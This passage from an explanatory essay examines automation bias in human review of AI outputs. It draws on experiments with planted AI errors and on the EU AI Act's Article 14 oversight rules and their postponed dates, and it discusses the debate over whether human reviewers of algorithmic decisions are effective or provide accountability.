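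The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, meaning that they gave the AI's score an agreement rating of 1 or 2. They also gave a 1 or 2 to 10% of the scores that the AI had got roughly right. They caught 29% of the planted errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off.

Doubting the AI's score rarely led the experts to change their own. They revised 21% of their ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was roughly right. This isn't necessarily a failure, because keeping one's own rating can be the correct response to a bad AI score. The experts' agreement ratings show that they could often tell good scores from bad ones, but a designer who logged only the revisions would miss this. A review screen should therefore let people flag a doubt without changing the answer.

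Flags like these still take work to resolve. Suppose reviewers with the same two rates check 1,000 AI outputs, 50 of them wrong. They flag 22 of the errors and 95 of the correct outputs, and miss the other 28 errors. Whoever follows up has to examine more than five flags for each error found.

The 44% is less certain than it looks because its 312 ratings came from 12 experts judging the same 26 errors. The margin of error would be about 5 or 6 points if the ratings were independent, and about 19 points if every expert had found the same errors easy and the same ones hard. The true margin lies somewhere between. Experts might catch fewer errors in ordinary work, because Dong and colleagues warned the participants that the AI could be wrong and had originally altered 34 of its 120 scores. But they might catch more errors of other kinds, since a wrong date should be easier to recognise than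 a wrong score for pacing.

The study also illustrates why the people who establish the right answers shouldn't see the AI's output. A researcher who had read the AI's comments set the reference scores. After the experts saw the AI's ratings, their average error on unaltered items fell by 0.14 points when measured against those scores, but by only 0.05 to 0.10 when measured against the experts' own blinded ratings, combined in four different ways. No group rated the videos a second time without the AI, so practice may explain some of even the smaller improvement.

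### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act is unusual among laws in naming automation bias. Its rule on human oversight, published on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education and credit assessment. Companies that supply these systems must enable the people who oversee them to understand the systems' limits, interpret the output correctly, override it, and "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on it too much.

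Awareness alone is a weak safeguard. Pathologists who said that earlier diagnoses didn't influence them were influenced anyway, and people who were told that an AI was overconfident became too sceptical of its correct advice. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's awareness requirement puts the duty on providers and doesn't adequately address system design and context of use, which also cause the bias. It adds that this requirement will be hard to enforce. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily cover effective oversight. A randomised comparison could supply some of the missing evidence by measuring how many more errors people leave uncorrected when they see the AI's verdict.

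#### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that picks a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

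The rule does not require blinding. The two people are confirming a match the AI has already made, so they will normally know its result, and nothing in the article stops the second person from seeing the first one's decision. "Separately" presumably means each must do their own check. According to a recital in the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one of the two may be the person operating the system, and it could be enough for the system to log their separate verifications automatically.

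An organisation could still hide the first person's answer from the second, with good reason. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people who saw the AI's verdict from the start followed 28% of its wrong verdicts. If two people each independently confirmed 28% of false matches, both would confirm about 8% of them, compared with 28% if the second person always copied the first. Some faces are hard for everyone, so the real figure would probably be above 8% even with the first answer hidden.

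#### When the rules apply

These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed them. That law took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

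Most systems in use before those dates will come under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same.

Even then, organisations will have to choose most of the measurements themselves. Yorke examined 37 British and EU documents on AI in public services and found that they call for testing and human oversight but leave important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. For example, the AI Act requires providers to define their metrics and thresholds in advance, and a British testing framework gives "more than 80% of sampled outputs judged acceptable" as an illustration. A system could reach that overall figure even if reviewers caught very few of its errors.

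### Do the rules expect too much of reviewers?

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies, including laws, official guidance and manuals for risk-assessment tools used in courts and child protection. He argues that the policies assume people can oversee an algorithm's individual decisions, which nobody has properly checked. He concludes that most research suggests people can't do so reliably. He also argues that the policies do harm as well as failing to help, because the promise of a human check makes it easier for a government to adopt a faulty algorithm.

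Experiments since then give Green's criticism some support, but they also show that reviewers catch some errors. The experts who watched teaching videos caught fewer than half of the planted errors, and the Strasbourg radiologists corrected about half of the first reader's errors. Whether that is good enough depends on how much harm a missed error does and how often reviewers overturn correct judgments. A general rule requiring "human oversight" doesn't address either.

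A common reply is that oversight is also meant to ensure that a person answers for the decision. Ghanem argues that people who expect to have to justify a decision make it more carefully, and that current rules don't allow anyone to hand this responsibility to a machine. On this view, a human reviewer might be worth having even if they rarely improved on the AI's verdicts.

Green anticipates the problem with this reply, which is that the person who signs off each case is usually a junior employee who didn't choose the algorithm, may have little time to check it, and can be blamed for its mistakes while the vendor and the agency avoid blame. Ghanem's framework partly meets this objection by separating the person who approves individual actions from a named owner, who sets the policy, accepts the remaining risk and answers for the results. That owner doesn't have to review any cases. Accountability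 is therefore a good reason to put someone in charge of the system, but not to have a person review every verdict.

Green wants governments to keep human oversight rather than leave decisions to algorithms. He proposes that an agency should have to justify using an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public approval before using it. The agency shouldn't build the algorithm into people's work without good evidence that they oversee it effectively and that it improves their decisions. For a second review, the four counts from a randomised test would be suitable evidence, provided the agency tested the same kind of reviewers, cases and time limits that it intends to use.
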